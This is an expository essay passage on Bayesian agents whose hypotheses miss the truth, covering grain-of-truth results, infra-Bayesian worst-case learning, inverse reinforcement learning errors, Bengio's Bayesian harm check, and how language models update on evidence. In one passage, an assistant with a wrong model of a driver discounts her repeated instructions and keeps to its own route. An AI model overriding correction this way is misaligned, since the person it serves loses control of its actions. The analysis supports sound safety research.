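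The assumption fails when the world contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses must be computable in a weak sense, and that AIXI itself is not computable even in that sense. An environment containing another AIXI is therefore missing from the hypothesis set, which was supposed to contain everything.

### When the world contains other learners

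Less powerful agents have the same difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly show each other a coin. Alice wins if the two sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed chance, estimates it by Bayes' rule, and makes the best reply. But the best reply is a definite choice that depends on the record so far. Since both choose this way, neither shows heads with a fixed chance, and each is wrong about the other. Their choices come in runs that tend to get longer.

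Bob could add Alice's method to his hypotheses, but his best reply to the larger set would be a new method, which Alice's set may not contain. Game theorists say that a prior has a grain of truth if it gives the other players' actual strategies positive probability. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a set of strategies that is broad enough to be interesting and also contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using.

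*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself, and it answers at random where any definite answer would create a paradox. If all the players have access to a reflective oracle, a Bayesian player's best strategy is among the strategies the others consider possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

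Demski and Garrabrant object that these agents need unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still consider the problem open because they want a general and natural set of strategies that contains its own learners.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel took another approach in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An agent may never learn the whole truth about a sequence of bits, but it could learn that every other bit is 0. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can therefore be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" contains every distribution with that property, however the remaining bits behave. The agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, not by an average over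 them.

Suppose a robot carries cups to a table, either through the hall or through the kitchen, and people in both places sometimes bump into it. Nobody can give a probability distribution for what the people will do, but the robot has two hypotheses about how often it will succeed:

| | Hall | Kitchen | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | at least 70% | at least 50% | 70%, through the hall |
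| Hypothesis 2 | at least 40% | at least 50% | 50%, through the kitchen |

The robot tries the hall 100 times and succeeds 45 times. If hypothesis 1 were true, the probability of so few successes would be below one in five million, whatever the people did. The robot therefore rejects hypothesis 1 and switches to the kitchen, and it doesn't need a model of the people to do so.

To measure how well such an agent learns, Kosoy compares its total reward with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis:

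regret after T rounds = T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − total reward

If hypothesis 2 is true, the robot could have counted on 50 successes in those 100 trips, so its regret is 5. When regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times as much regret, so the average regret per round falls to a tenth.

Kosoy (2024) proved the first such bounds in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees the outcome of each choice. When the hypotheses are linear constraints on the average outcome, the bound on regret grows as √T. Appel and Kosoy (2025) built a more general theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. It allows the environment to respond to the agent's past actions with any distribution that the true hypothesis permits. The theory covers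 tasks that involve several steps through a finite number of states, for which it improves the previous bound from T^(2/3) to √T.

Neither result addresses how long the computation takes. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm for a linear case that runs in practical time and whose regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. They had proved a T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T from their notes. The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes treated as possible and picks the option with the best worst case. It plays that option until the results stray too far from the region, and then enlarges the region. Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists for the changed versions. One such change is to let the possible outcomes form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent instead of a ball.

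All these theorems still assume that the set contains a true hypothesis, which is much easier to satisfy when hypotheses can be partial. The hypothesis "anything may happen" is always true, but it guarantees nothing, so the agent needs one that is both true and informative. If the robot succeeds only 30% of the time in both places, both of its hypotheses are false and the theorems don't apply.

The standard of success is also modest. If the robot would succeed 95% of the time in the kitchen and 60% in the hall, it could stay in the hall forever and have no regret under hypothesis 2, whose guarantee is only 50%. Appel and Kosoy's learners do better if the set also contains "at least 90% in the kitchen", because they approach the best guarantee of any true hypothesis in the set.

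### Remembering what might have happened

Worst-case choice also requires a change to Bayes' rule. In an example from the original introduction, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two games it is playing and has no probabilities for the two. In the first game, it gets 1 point for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

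The agent plans to say "tails" if it sees tails. If the coin lands heads and the agent simply discards the other possibility, both answers look equally bad, since each gets 0 in one of the games. But before the toss they were not equally good. The plan to say "tails" after tails was already worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first game and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. Adding the value of each answer after heads gives:

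| Answer after heads | First game | Second game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should say "tails". An infra-Bayesian update therefore stores, for each distribution, the reward the agent would have expected in the cases that did not occur. Without this record, the agent might abandon its best plan halfway through.

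In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built and tested a small agent of this kind. It chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often but, in risky worlds, also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior for whether it was in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered the 1,000-point loss in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior of 0.01 suffered it in 65% of runs, and one with the correct prior of 0.99 did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

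When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The experiment also provides little evidence about misspecification, because the Bayesian agent that failed had both risky and safe worlds in its hypothesis set. It failed because its prior was bad. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

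### Learning what people want

So far the agent has known what counts as a reward. An assistant that serves a person must often learn this too. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. People make mistakes, so the assistant needs a model of how goals lead to choices. If that model is wrong, the assistant may become certain of the wrong goal.

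Suppose a woman can drive home by the motorway or by a back road. She wants to get home soon and wrongly believes that the motorway is faster. The assistant knows that the back road is faster and considers two hypotheses, that she wants to get home soon and that she likes the motorway. It assumes that she knows the travel times, and that she picks the route that suits her goal 80% of the time and the other route by random error 20% of the time. Each motorway trip then multiplies the odds that she likes the motorway by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each back-road trip divides them by 4.

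If she takes the motorway on 14 of 20 trips, the odds that she likes the motorway rise from even to 4⁸, or about 65,500, to 1. After 70 motorway trips out of 100, they are more than 10²⁴ to 1. If the assistant then drives for her, it will take the slower road every day.

The designers could add a third hypothesis, that she wants to get home soon but thinks the motorway is faster. This prevents the false certainty but doesn't reveal her goal. The new hypothesis also predicts that she will take the motorway 80% of the time, so the assistant can't distinguish it from the hypothesis that she likes the motorway, however many trips it observes. The assistant would have to ask her, or show her the travel times and see whether she changes route.

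*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies wrong models of behaviour in general, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concerns how much such errors matter. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies one such error, in which the assistant is wrong about the options a person had.

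The same drive shows how serious that error can be. This time the woman knows the travel times, but the back road is closed on 10 of the 20 days. She takes the motorway on those 10 days and on 2 of the others, and the back road on the remaining 8. An assistant that doesn't know about the closures counts 12 motorway trips against 8 and arrives at odds of 256 to 1 that she likes the motorway. But she had no choice on the 10 closure days, so they aren't evidence of what she wants. The other 10 days favour, by 4,096 to 1, the hypothesis that she wants to get home soon.

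An assistant that is unsure of someone's goal has a reason to accept correction, because an instruction is evidence about the goal. But the researcher Ryan Carey has argued that an agent with a wrong model may see no reason to do so. Suppose the driver hears a traffic report after the first 20 trips and tells the assistant to take the back road. If it treats her instruction as one more choice that is right 80% of the time, the odds fall from about 65,500 to 1 to about 16,400 to 1. The assistant concludes that she made a mistake and stays on the motorway. She would have to give the instruction eight times to bring the odds to even, and forty times if the assistant had watched 100 trips.

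A better model of instructions would help, for instance one that assumes people rarely give them by mistake. The assistant's designers could also make it obey regardless of what it believes about her goals. But Demski and Garrabrant suggest that modelling people gets harder as the system becomes more capable. They compare the system to someone trying to help a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if the helper sets up the questions in the right way.

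### A Bayesian safety check

Some researchers want to use Bayesian inference to block harmful actions rather than to choose good ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out the aim of basing quantitative safety guarantees on Bayesian posteriors in his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023). He has pursued related ideas in a programme called Scientist AI.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check on each action before an AI system takes it. They compare the system's theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the right member may be outvoted. The check instead finds the theory with the largest value of

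posterior probability × probability of harm

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate of the risk. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give an action a 1%, 5% and 40% chance of causing harm. The average is 6.1%, but the products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.04, so the check reports 40%. A system that refuses any action with a risk above 10% would refuse this one.

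Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from an unchanging process, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Any other theory can then have a larger product only if it gives harm a higher probability. They don't establish how much data is enough.

Both the proof and the bounds for observations that are not independent require the true theory to have a positive prior. According to a remark in the paper, when the true theory is missing, the theories with the smallest KL divergence from it can take its place in the convergence result. But the bound on harm can still fail, because the theory with the smallest divergence may underestimate the danger.

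Suppose a machine causes harm in 3% of its operations, and two theories with equal starting probability put the rate at 1% and 10%. The 1% theory has the smaller divergence, 0.013 against 0.037. After 33 operations with one harmful result, the odds for the 1% theory are only about 2 to 1. The 10% theory still has the larger product, so the check reports 10%, which is safe. After 1,000 operations with 30 harmful results, the odds for the 1% theory are about 14 billion to 1, so the additional data lead the check to report 1%, a third of the real risk.

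The problem may be worse if the system never observes harm directly. Bengio and colleagues allow a theory's probability of harm to come from a separate specification, such as one that a language model writes. The posterior then reflects only how well each theory predicts what the system observes, and a theory may predict that very well but be badly wrong about harm.

A partial hypothesis, such as "harm occurs in at most 5% of operations", would be true of this machine. If the system could learn such limits, it wouldn't need the exact probability, but it would still need a limit that is true and low enough to permit useful actions.

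### Do language models update like Bayesians?

All of this assumes an agent that follows Bayes' rule or a deliberate replacement for it. Many current agents run on large language models, which developers train to predict text. These models can adapt to examples in a prompt without further training, and some researchers interpret this in-context learning as Bayesian inference. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops a theory based on this interpretation, with error bounds that depend on the number and length of the training prompts.

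*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses controlled experiments in which small models closely matched posterior predictions that the researchers could calculate exactly. It warns that this match doesn't show that training itself is Bayesian updating over the model's weights. The theory also doesn't show that a language model responds to an arbitrary prompt by Bayesian inference.

Larger models do less well in more varied tests. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) examined whether language models had mutually consistent beliefs and could recover a known posterior. Across their scenarios, the models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating on information in the prompt.

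Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave language models dice rolls and other random data from processes that changed over time. The models' updates resembled Bayesian posteriors, but a rule that gradually discounts old evidence described them better. At each step, the rule multiplies the weight of earlier observations by a factor below 1, which varied between models.

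With a factor of 0.9, for example, an observation from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as the latest one, and all past observations together never count for more than ten new ones. This would limit the false certainty about the fair coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, because the odds could never exceed 58 to 1. But the same limit would apply if the chance of heads really were 0.6, so the forecaster could never become more certain than that of the true hypothesis.
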